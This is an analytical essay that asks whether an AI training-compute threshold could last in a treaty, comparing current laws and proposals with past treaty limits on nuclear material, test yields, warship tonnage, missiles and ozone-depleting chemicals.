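# Would a training-compute limit last in a treaty? Compute thresholds tested against past treaty numbers

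## What compute thresholds are and where they are used

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, set in a law or agreement, at which training an AI model starts to have legal consequences for the developer. The European Union uses 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. California uses 10^26. Several groups want governments to set a threshold by treaty, and some want to ban all training above it.

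Whether a compute threshold would last in a treaty depends on two things: whether companies and inspectors can count the operations reliably, and whether the count continues to indicate the same level of model capability as when negotiators chose it. That level can change because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations.

### From one operation to a training run

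A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used to train it. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of real numbers. A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. To train a language model, a computer feeds it text in small pieces, has it predict the next piece, and adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. Each piece of text takes several operations for every parameter, and a large model trains on trillions of pieces, so the total runs to 10^24 operations or more.

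A compute threshold applies to the total number of operations a training run has used by the time it ends, which is easy to confuse with the speed chipmakers advertise, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) converts speed to total operations for one chip, Nvidia's A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. By the same arithmetic, one A100 running at full speed for a year performs about 10^22 FLOP. The EU's threshold therefore equals the output of a thousand such chips over a year, and California's equals that of ten thousand. These comparisons give only the scale, because real training runs fall well short of full speed and newer chips are much faster.

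Developers pay for so much computation because it has tended to produce better models. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. As training compute C grows, with the model and its data growing in step, the loss L (the model's average error in predicting text) falls along a smooth curve, roughly L = E + a·C^(−b). Here E is the error that no amount of training removes, and a and b are constants fitted to experiments. The exponent b is small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the removable part of the loss by about 11 per cent, and a hundred times the compute would cut it by about 21 per cent. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater potential for harm. The first of these links is looser than the link between compute and loss, and the second is looser still.

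The small exponent also helps explain why training compute has grown so fast. Heim and Koessler put the growth at about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the compute used in the largest runs grows tenfold in about twenty months, enough to go from the European threshold to the Californian one.

### Why regulators chose this quantity

Regulators cannot measure how dangerous a model will be before it exists, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that tracks danger. Heim and Koessler reviewed the candidates. Risk estimates, tests of a model's capabilities, and effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods) would all track danger more closely than training compute does, but they are much harder to measure. The number of users, another option, is unknown until release.

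Compute has practical advantages over other measures. A developer has to plan and budget for a large run, so it can estimate the total before the run starts, while an authority can still act. Outsiders can also check the figure, because a cloud company that rents out the chips knows roughly how many it supplied and for how long, even without seeing the model's design. And because operations cost money, a high threshold exempts small firms without anyone having to list them. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, made the link to cost explicit. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing.

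Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to dodge, because a developer that trains with less compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, which is what the regulator wanted. This holds only for a given set of methods, since better methods let developers train equally capable models with less compute. Heim and Koessler answer that better algorithms are gradual progress in the field and should not count as circumvention. That is a fair description of developers' motives, but a treaty's threshold becomes less effective whether or not anyone intends to evade it.

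*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists nearly the same advantages, but it is not an independent endorsement because Heim is an author of both works. California's current statute, SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), is better evidence of what lawmakers value. Each year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These factors all concern ease of counting. The statute also addresses what the count should mean, by requiring that the definition reflect technological developments and apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

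Specialists question how well compute thresholds track capability. Erben and colleagues report that capability has become less closely correlated with the compute used in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Developers now also make models more capable by letting them reason for longer in use and by training them on data that other models generate. Erben and colleagues recommend using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, and no longer tying it to a fixed level of capability. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, had argued in 2024 that such thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that this critique neglects the thresholds' purpose as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

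This leaves some ambiguity about which models the threshold is meant to identify. "The most advanced models of the day" are a group that changes over time, while "models capable of catastrophic harm" are a more or less fixed group, so a threshold can keep identifying one after it has stopped identifying the other.

### The numbers in law and in proposals

The main thresholds stood as follows in early December 2026.

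| Instrument | Date | Number (FLOP) | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^26 | Developers notify the government, report security measures and share test results | Revoked, January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | August 2024 | 10^25 | Rebuttable presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, test, mitigate and report | In force; duties apply since August 2025 |
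| European Commission guidelines | July 2025 | 10^23 | One sign that a model is "general-purpose", with lighter duties | In use |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; published safety frameworks from large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | 10^26 | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
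| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | 10^26 | Federal duties close to those of the states | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | July 2026 | 10^26 | Federal duties that rise with the developer's size | In House committee; a revised bill has followed |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | October 2026 | 10^25 | Model counts as frontier | Leaked draft |
| Agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2025 | 10^24, and 10^22 | Ban on training above 10^24; monitoring from 10^22 | Proposal |

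Under European law, a model is classed as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and it is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, consolidated wording of July 2026). A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the figure as an initial one, meant to capture the most advanced models, and the Commission has the power to amend it. The lower threshold of 10^23, used to identify general-purpose models, is even less decisive. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a model above it must also be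 able to generate language, images or video and perform a wide range of tasks competently, and that a model below it may still qualify.

American drafters have used the number as a definition instead, with no presumption to rebut. In California, a "frontier model" is a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The same wording appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that the act, as amended in March 2026, has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a note from the law firm Cooley, says the amended act closely tracks California's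 statute. Illinois has since enacted a frontier-AI law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft in Congress took its definition of a frontier model largely from the states. A 2025 federal bill had also used a threshold of 10^26, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act used the same threshold. Its sponsors announced it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

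The wide agreement on 10^26 looks more like copying than a finding about where danger begins. The figure dates from the 2023 executive order, and in 2024 Heim and Koessler stressed how uncertain the risk was at any given amount of compute. California has written some of this copying into law, since its Department of Technology must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards when it recommends an update. A number set by treaty would probably spread the same way, along with any mistake in it.

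Legislators have also been reluctant to rely on a compute threshold alone, and have added financial tests for developers whose models exceed it. California and New York reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two financial tiers, both measured over three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, and a licensed outside body would assess its safety practices. Financial tests would be awkward in a treaty, where a developer may be a government laboratory with no revenue.

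The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 is disputed. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic was circulating a draft bill to lawmakers, which *Politico* published. The draft set the threshold at 10^25, and the investor David Sacks objected that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticized the same draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both complaints can be true, because a low threshold can bring many developers under a law that requires little of them.

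No treaty in force contains a compute threshold, though researchers and advocates have proposed them. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in 2023 based on a global compute cap. Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 that training above a threshold should require strict oversight, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, has proposed hard limits on the computation used to train and run models. The most detailed numbers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. China's position matters to all these proposals, and Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that included training compute among its criteria for "critical AI". Because no such treaty is in force, any judgment of how a compute threshold would fare in one is partly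 a forecast and has to rely on the record of numbers in other agreements.

### Triggers and caps

The compute thresholds now in law trigger duties such as notification or testing, but training above them remains lawful. MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP would prohibit all training above it.

Some bills now before Congress fall between the two. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model but would not restrict training. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes further. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, impose limits on how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Training compute is the obvious input. If the Center limited it, the United States would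 have something close to a domestic cap, which the Center could presumably also change.

The same error does more harm in a cap than in a trigger. If the number is too low and catches a harmless model, a trigger only costs the developer some paperwork and the price of tests, which come back clean. A cap prevents the developer from training the model, so its benefits are lost, along with the evidence that would have exposed the mistake. If the number is too high and a dangerous model comes in under it, European regulators could still designate that model on other grounds. Under a treaty that consisted only of a cap, the training would be lawful, and a government that objected could not claim a breach.

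Disputes over counting are also more serious under a cap than under a trigger. If two governments estimate the same training run at 0.8 and 1.6 times the threshold, a cap makes their disagreement a dispute over whether a state has broken the treaty, rather than over a late notification. A cap also creates a stronger motive to design around the threshold, because evading it yields a model that no rival is allowed to have, while evading a trigger only avoids paperwork.

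Supporters of a cap can reasonably reply that it should leave a margin for error. MIRI's ban starts at a hundredth of California's threshold, so far below the largest runs that miscounting their compute by a factor of two would hardly matter. But the margin also forbids many models that European and American law leave alone, and monitoring from 10^22 operations means tracking work that a single A100 could do in a year. Whether this is justified depends on how bad the worst missed model would be, and someone who expects irreversible harm will accept the loss of many harmless models.

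Heim and Koessler, writing about domestic regulation, argue that compute thresholds should serve as triggers. Regulators would use compute to choose which models to scrutinize, then base the developer's obligations on what they find. Heim and Koessler also accept precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided the authorities can lift them once they prove unnecessary. A ban on training has trouble meeting that condition, because the banned model is never built and so can't be tested.

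## What made past treaty numbers last or fail

Governments have put numeric limits into arms-control and environmental agreements for about a century. Each of these limits applied to a proxy, as a compute threshold does. Some worked for decades, while others stayed in force after they had stopped separating what the parties feared from what they were happy to allow.

### Three questions for any number

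One factor is whether the link between the measured quantity and the feared harm stays fixed. A kilogram of plutonium behaves the same way now as it did in 1945, but naval architects learn to put more fighting power into a ton of warship. The link is strong if the amount needed to cause the harm has barely changed since the negotiators picked their number.

For two inspectors to reach the same count, the parties must agree on what to include, and the inspectors need instruments good enough to tell which side of the limit a case falls on. A treaty can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

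Treaties differ in how easily the parties can change a number. Change is easiest when a standing body can set a new figure that binds every member without national parliaments having to ratify it. It is hardest when the number is in the treaty's text and only a new agreement can change it.

A treaty number can be closely linked to what it is meant to limit but badly counted, or the reverse. Revision matters most where the link is weak, because a limit whose meaning drifts has to change to keep covering the right things. A number succeeds if it still covers them. It may therefore be durable even if the parties have changed it many times by their own procedure, and it is fragile if it remains in the legal text but no longer covers the right things.

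### Plutonium, uranium and the skill of the designer

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, plans its visits around a "significant quantity" of each material that could go into a bomb. The figure is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction. The agency defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, with an allowance for material lost in manufacture. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that these figures are not the minimum a bomb requires, although people often read them that way. The agency tries to inspect often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits.

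The physics behind the IAEA's figures does not change, but the amount of metal a bomb needs also depends on its design. An implosion bomb squeezes its core, and the harder it squeezes, the less metal it needs. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki used 6.1 kilograms of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20 kilotons (thousands of tons) of TNT. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, estimated that the same design with 3 kilograms would still have produced 1 kiloton, and that a highly skilled designer could get 1 kiloton from 1 kilogram of plutonium or 2.5 of enriched uranium. They asked the agency to lower its thresholds to 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 of uranium-235.

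Bomb design resembles AI training in that better methods get more from the same input, but bomb designers made most of their gains early. In 1951 the United States tested a device with 1 to 2 kilograms of plutonium and a yield of about 1 kiloton, sixteen years before the United Nations document that the IAEA cites for its figures. The IAEA's number was therefore too high from the start, rather than becoming outdated as designs improved. Knowledge of how to build smaller bombs spread later. An older IAEA glossary treated these bombs as special cases that only states with existing nuclear weapons could build. Cochran and Paine replied that the key information had since reached the open literature.

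Experts disagreed about lowering the figures, according to press reports that Cochran and Paine reprinted. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, wanted the plutonium figure cut to 4 kilograms at most. Carson Mark, a former head of weapon design at Los Alamos, accepted that sophisticated designers could build a weapon with less plutonium but doubted that terrorists could, and called a lower official standard a "self-deluding mistake". IAEA spokesman David Kyd conceded that the figures were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said, adding that lower thresholds could easily double the agency's $68 million annual spending on inspections.

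On paper, the IAEA's figures for "significant quantities" of nuclear material are among the easiest treaty numbers to change. The standard safeguards agreement uses the term, but the figures come from an expert group's recommendation. The IAEA reviewed them repeatedly. Its head of safeguards wrote in a 1994 letter to Cochran and Paine that the agency had considered the physics, the spread of weapons technology and the cost of inspection each time, and had found too little reason for a change. The figures are the same today. The US Department of Energy, with a different adversary in mind, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Moore points out that if the IAEA used that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money.

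Sealed items are easy to count, but loose powder in a plant is harder to account for. Cochran and Paine give the example of a fuel factory that processes 700 kilograms of plutonium a year, of which about 15 kilograms stay behind in the equipment. If the operator can measure that residue to within 10 per cent, the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kilograms a year. The uncertainty would take about five years to approach the official threshold of 8 kilograms, but it would pass a 1-kilogram threshold within the first year, and inspectors would then have to ask for a shutdown and a clean-out. The threshold that best fits bomb physics may therefore cost more to enforce than governments will pay.

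The IAEA also draws a line at 20 per cent enrichment, the share of uranium-235 in the uranium. At or above 20 per cent, a significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and below it 75. That works out to 125 kilograms of uranium at exactly 20 per cent, and about 380 at 19.75 per cent. This threefold jump does not reflect a physical change, because uranium becomes less useful for weapons gradually as enrichment falls. The line is useful because laboratories can measure enrichment precisely and will agree on the result, but anyone can work just beneath it. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, to whose article Moore was responding, has recently raised the issue of the weapon potential of reactor fuel enriched to just under 20 per cent.

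### Kilotons and the rock under Nevada

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. The number had little to do with any natural boundary. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and the American side then raised its own offer because the secretary of defense insisted on at least 150. Seismologists could have monitored any of the three limits, and the highest interfered least with American weapons plans.

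Yield, the energy an explosion releases, is about as physical a quantity as a treaty could limit, but neither side could observe the other's yields directly. Each had to infer them from seismic waves. Analysts first calculated a magnitude M from the size of the waves at many stations. They then found the yield Y, in kilotons, by solving an equation of the form M = A + B·log Y + bias correction. The constants A and B came from past explosions of known yield, and the bias correction allowed for differences in the rock beneath each test site. Because the equation contains a logarithm, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) gives a formula for one type of wave in which a 300-kiloton test registers only about 0.2 magnitude units higher than a 150-kiloton test.

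The problem was the bias correction. American analysts had fitted their equation mostly to tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic waves' energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on cold, old rock that transmits waves strongly, so a Soviet test looked bigger than a Nevada test of the same yield. The United States had evidence of this effect before the treaty existed. In 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton device under an Alaskan island, and the Nevada equation put the yield at 300 kilotons.

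Both governments said they would observe the limit from 1976, before ratifying the treaty, and the US Air Force's monitoring centre soon reported Soviet tests well above it. The centre's scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the formula needed a bias correction, but recommended one about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the US government's repeated accusations of "likely" Soviet violations from 1981 to 1990.

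The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found the charge unsupported. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many came out above the limit. This is expected because measurements of a test at exactly 150 kilotons will be too high about half the time. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) also traced the accusations to a failure to allow for geology. These sources overlap somewhat, since van der Vink had directed the Office's study, and Paine worked for a group that favoured a complete test ban. Better evidence comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American warheads and also concluded, from its own statistical study, that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

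Officials who made the accusations argued that violations had become more important. Robert Barker, the chief American negotiator on testing, told the Senate in 1987 that most Soviet intercontinental missiles now carried warheads of around 500 kilotons. A secret test at 300 to 450 kilotons could therefore matter more than it would have in 1974. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the limit came to matter less over the same period, because more accurate missiles needed less explosive power and designers had become better at predicting high yields from smaller tests. On either account, the military significance of 150 kilotons had changed within about a decade, even though a kiloton was still the same amount of explosive energy.

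A state could not rely on random error to hide a violation, although Barker's side also treated the uncertainty as room for cheating. American officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements would fall between half and twice the true yield. A state that tested at 300 kilotons would then have less than one chance in forty of appearing to comply, and an equal chance of appearing to have tested at over 600. Analysts can reduce random error by combining independent methods. Three methods, each accurate to a factor of two, together give a factor of about 1.5. Averaging does not remove a systematic error such as the one in the Nevada formula. Correcting it requires calibration, in which both sides record the waves from explosions whose yield they already know.

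The treaty provided for an exchange of calibration data, but only after ratification. The US Senate twice failed to ratify, in part because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. Those doubts delayed the exchange that would have settled them, and the two governments did not trade the data until June 1988. The United States also classified its values of A and B, so the Soviet side could not reproduce the American figures. Even the unit was slightly imprecise, because a yield includes only the "prompt" energy of an explosion and the Office of Technology Assessment found no generally accepted definition of "prompt".

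President Reagan wanted to use a cable instead, buried about ten metres from the bomb, to record how fast the shock wave crushed it. The two countries tried this method on each other's tests in 1988. At the American test, in Nevada, the cable gave a reading of 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation, while Soviet seismologists measured 140 from afar. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) puts the Soviet test that September at 113 kilotons, calculated from two kinds of seismic wave.

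An understanding about minor breaches helped keep such readings from wrecking the agreement. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists, reproduces the understanding, which the Soviet side first suggested. Under it, "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations but could lead to consultations. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, avoided much of the measurement problem by counting each missile of a given type as carrying an agreed number of warheads.

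New protocols, negotiated from 1987 to 1990, allowed both the cable method and on-site inspection, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last test. The limit never changed. The Office of Technology Assessment had sketched an alternative in which the parties would start from a threshold they could already monitor, such as 10 kilotons, and lower it at periodic reviews as their instruments and confidence improved.

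### What counts as a ton of battleship

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was meant to stop a naval building race among the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It fixed the relative size of their battle fleets, at 15:15:10 for the first three, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, and it limited the size of each new ship. The official British text (UK Foreign Office, 1924) allowed Britain two new capital ships of up to 35,000 tons "standard displacement" each. Under the treaty, a capital ship, broadly a battleship, was any warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaced over 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches.

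A ship's displacement is its weight, which depends on what is on board. Navies that had to cross the Pacific needed far more fuel than navies that stayed in the Mediterranean, so a limit on fully loaded weight would have penalized the Pacific navies. The negotiators therefore defined standard displacement as the weight of a ship ready for war, with crew, ammunition and stores, "but without fuel or reserve boiler feed water on board". Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, remarks that no ship was ever in this condition but that the definition proved a useful compromise. The counting rule was good in that every party knew what to include, but the treaty provided for no inspectors, and governments declared their own figures. Naval Gazing describes extensive cheating and names Japan's Mogami-class cruisers as probably the worst case.

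The boundaries between classes of ship also caused problems. The 1922 treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller ones escaped the carrier limits. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, which the same powers negotiated in London in 1930, closed this gap by covering any ship built to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". It also had to specify that a flight platform on a cruiser did not make the cruiser a carrier. By 1936, the definitions in the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* referred to design speed and the number of devices for launching aircraft, and each revision had required another conference and treaty.

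Under any definition, tonnage would have become a worse measure of naval power, because designers kept finding ways to put more into a given weight and aircraft made the battleship secondary within twenty years. In 1922 the negotiators had limited the battleship, the weapon they feared most, more tightly than its successor. But the treaty ended because Japan no longer accepted the smaller fleet that the ratio gave it, not because tonnage was loosely counted or had become a worse measure. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and was free of the limits at the end of 1936. The 1936 treaty kept the 35,000-ton limit for the remaining powers and reduced the largest permitted gun to 14 inches, but sensibly made the gun limit depend on whether all the 1922 parties accepted it.

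### A missile limit that caught drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which dates from 1987, is a voluntary arrangement among 35 states that restrict exports of missiles able to carry weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest category covers rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, members apply a "strong presumption" against exporting them.

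For ballistic missiles, the two figures describe the danger fairly well, because a heavy warhead needs a powerful rocket in any decade. It is also fairly clear which missiles exceed them, though range depends on load, so an exporter has to judge how far a system could fly with 500 kilograms on board rather than rely on its advertised range. Drones created a problem for the limits because the category's wording, reproduced in CSIS's *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, includes reconnaissance and target drones along with cruise missiles. In 1987 few reconnaissance drones were large enough to exceed the limits. Later ones, such as the American Reaper and Global Hawk, exceed both because they stay in the air for a day or more and carry heavy sensors.

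In this case the number failed because it covered too much. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* argues that many such drones meet the definition without posing the nuclear threat the regime was meant to prevent, and calls the regime "gravely out of date" in how it treats them. The site belongs to Christopher Ford, who ran the State Department's nonproliferation bureau when the United States changed its policy in 2020, so this is a participant's defence of the change. But the technical point is hard to dispute, because a slow drone is a poor way to deliver a nuclear weapon against a defended target, however much it can lift.

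Members can change the guidelines only by consensus, so the United States changed its reading of them instead. In 2020 it stopped applying the presumption of denial to selected drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. In effect, it added speed to the existing measures of range and payload so that the limits would track the danger again. The Biden administration kept that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. In September 2025 the State Department went further and began to review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews sales of crewed fighter aircraft.

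Commercial rivalry also played a part. One American official told Reuters that the new policy would keep the United States from "ceding that space to Turkey and China". Some critics want to go further. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls the 2025 change modest and argues that the selective spread of capable American missiles and drones is part of the solution. Because this disagreement is about the regime's purpose, a better number would not settle it. The American changes also set a precedent that any other member can now use to reinterpret the limits for its own products.

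### Ozone limits that the parties could move

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) was an agreement to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and aerosol cans. At first it required developed countries only to halve their production and consumption from 1986 levels. Scientists soon concluded that this was too little. If the treaty had not allowed the 50 per cent figure to change, that number would have failed.

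Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol* lets the parties adjust the size and timing of its cuts on the basis of regular scientific assessments. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting. The parties first seek consensus and, if they cannot reach it, vote, with a two-thirds majority needed. Parliaments do not have to ratify the change. It binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice, as the notes to the *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* explain.

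The parties first used this procedure in London on 29 June 1990. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records that those adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists further rounds in 1992, 1995 and 1997, and another followed in 1999. Some changes were small. One change in the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995) lowered a percentage used to limit hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which are milder substitutes for CFCs, from 3.1 to 2.8. Few treaties let their members make such small corrections so easily. The shipping convention MARPOL has a comparable procedure, which its members used to cut the sulfur limit for ship fuel from 3.5 to 0.5 per cent in 2020.

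The parties can also revise the way they count. Some ozone-destroying chemicals do more damage per tonne than others, so the treaty multiplies the tonnage of each by its "ozone depleting potential" and adds up the results. Annexes list the potentials, and Article 2 lets the parties adjust them as the science improves. If chemists discover that a substance is twice as harmful as they thought, the parties can double its potential without changing the limit. The nuclear test treaty also depended on a conversion factor, but each side chose its own and the Americans kept theirs secret.

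The adjustment power covers only chemicals already on the lists. Adding a new one takes a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The voting rule for adjustments was also contentious. The original two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which favoured the biggest users. A 1990 amendment, in the text published by UNEP, replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. A revision rule has to settle which countries can outvote others, and governments may find that harder to agree on than the number.

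Chemistry also helped. A tonne of a given CFC destroys the same amount of ozone whoever makes it, and no manufacturer can engineer it to destroy more. Governments count production, imports and exports, which leave commercial records unless the goods are smuggled. The parties had to revise the limits because they had learned more about the fixed link between tonnage and ozone loss. A procedure that can handle better knowledge of a stable danger might not keep up with a danger that changes every year.

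### Flexible treaties in general

Most treaties are far more obscure than these five, and research on larger samples shows that states commonly plan for change. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), by the University of Michigan political scientist Barbara Koremenos, models governments that learn only through experience how an agreement will divide its benefits. The greater this uncertainty, the more the governments gain from limiting the agreement's duration and planning to renegotiate. Her 2005 paper, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested a related model on a random sample of agreements. States used fixed durations more when uncertainty was greater and when they were more averse to risk, and less when fixed durations were more burdensome.

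*The Continent of International Law*, a later book by the same author, finds that most agreements in a random sample have a finite duration, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of the economic ones. This contradicts a common belief among scholars that states make their promises credible by limiting their own freedom to act later. Governments also renegotiate existing agreements. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, argue that they do so when they learn what their commitments mean in practice.

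These findings explain when states choose flexibility, but they do not show that flexible treaties achieve more. An expiry date is also much less targeted than Montreal's adjustments, because it reopens the whole agreement and not only the number. Still, the findings suggest that a revision clause for a compute threshold would not be unusual, since governments that know little about where AI is heading have the kind of uncertainty that leads states to ask for one.

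### Where the cases resist the test

Five well-known cases can show how a treaty number fails, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens. People remember these treaties because something dramatic happened to them, and a random sample might include many limits that worked for decades without anyone writing about them.

Several treaty numbers have stayed in force without all three features, so they would contradict the test if lasting meant only staying in force. The IAEA has kept its 8-kilogram figure unrevised for over half a century despite expert criticism. Both superpowers said they were observing the 150-kiloton limit throughout the years they disagreed about the count. The 300-kilometre and 500-kilogram figures are still in the missile guidelines nearly four decades on. These numbers probably stayed in force partly because they constrained their parties little. American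 officials chose 150 kilotons because it barely constrained them, and both sides rushed through high-yield tests before the limit took effect. Japan, by contrast, left the naval limits, which constrained it a great deal. The three questions concern the design of a number and cannot predict whether governments will want to keep it. That matters more for a cap on training than for a trigger, because a cap constrains its parties more.

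The IAEA case also shows that permission to revise a number does not ensure revision, because the members who would bear the burden of a stricter number can decline to adopt one. The Montreal Protocol's parties, by contrast, had regular scientific assessments that kept revision on their agenda, and industry could sell them substitutes for the restricted chemicals.

Judged by the stricter standard of whether each number did its intended job, no case flatly contradicts the test. No number did well on all three questions and then failed, or did badly on all three and succeeded. This is weak support, because only Montreal's limits did well on all three, and a fairly small group of producers and those substitutes also helped them. More than one case supports the contrast between count and link. The test-ban parties eventually fixed a bad count by sharing data and giving each other access to their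 sites. Nobody found a way of measuring tonnage or payload that would restore what those numbers had once meant, so the only remedies were to change the limit or add another quantity beside it.

| Number | What it stood for | Is the link fixed? | Same count? | Revision without a new treaty? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg of plutonium; 25 kg of uranium-235 | Enough material for a first bomb | Mostly; design skill lowers the amount | Yes for sealed items, less so in bulk plants | Yes, but never used | Still guides inspections; probably too high |
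| 20% enrichment | Border of weapon-usable uranium | Yes, though the cut-off is a convention | Yes | Yes, but never used | Durable so far |
| 150 kilotons | Power of newly tested warheads | Partly; its military meaning shifted | No at first; much better after 1988 | No | Observed, but in dispute for over a decade |
| 35,000 tons | Fighting power of a battleship | No | Clear definition, no inspection | No | Fragile |
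| 300 km and 500 kg | Ability to deliver a nuclear weapon | Yes for ballistic missiles, no for drones | Mostly | Only by consensus; the US reinterpreted it alone | Fragile for drones |
| 50% of 1986 CFC levels | Damage to the ozone layer | Yes | Mostly | Yes, and often used | Durable through revision |

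## Export limits on computer performance: the closest precedent

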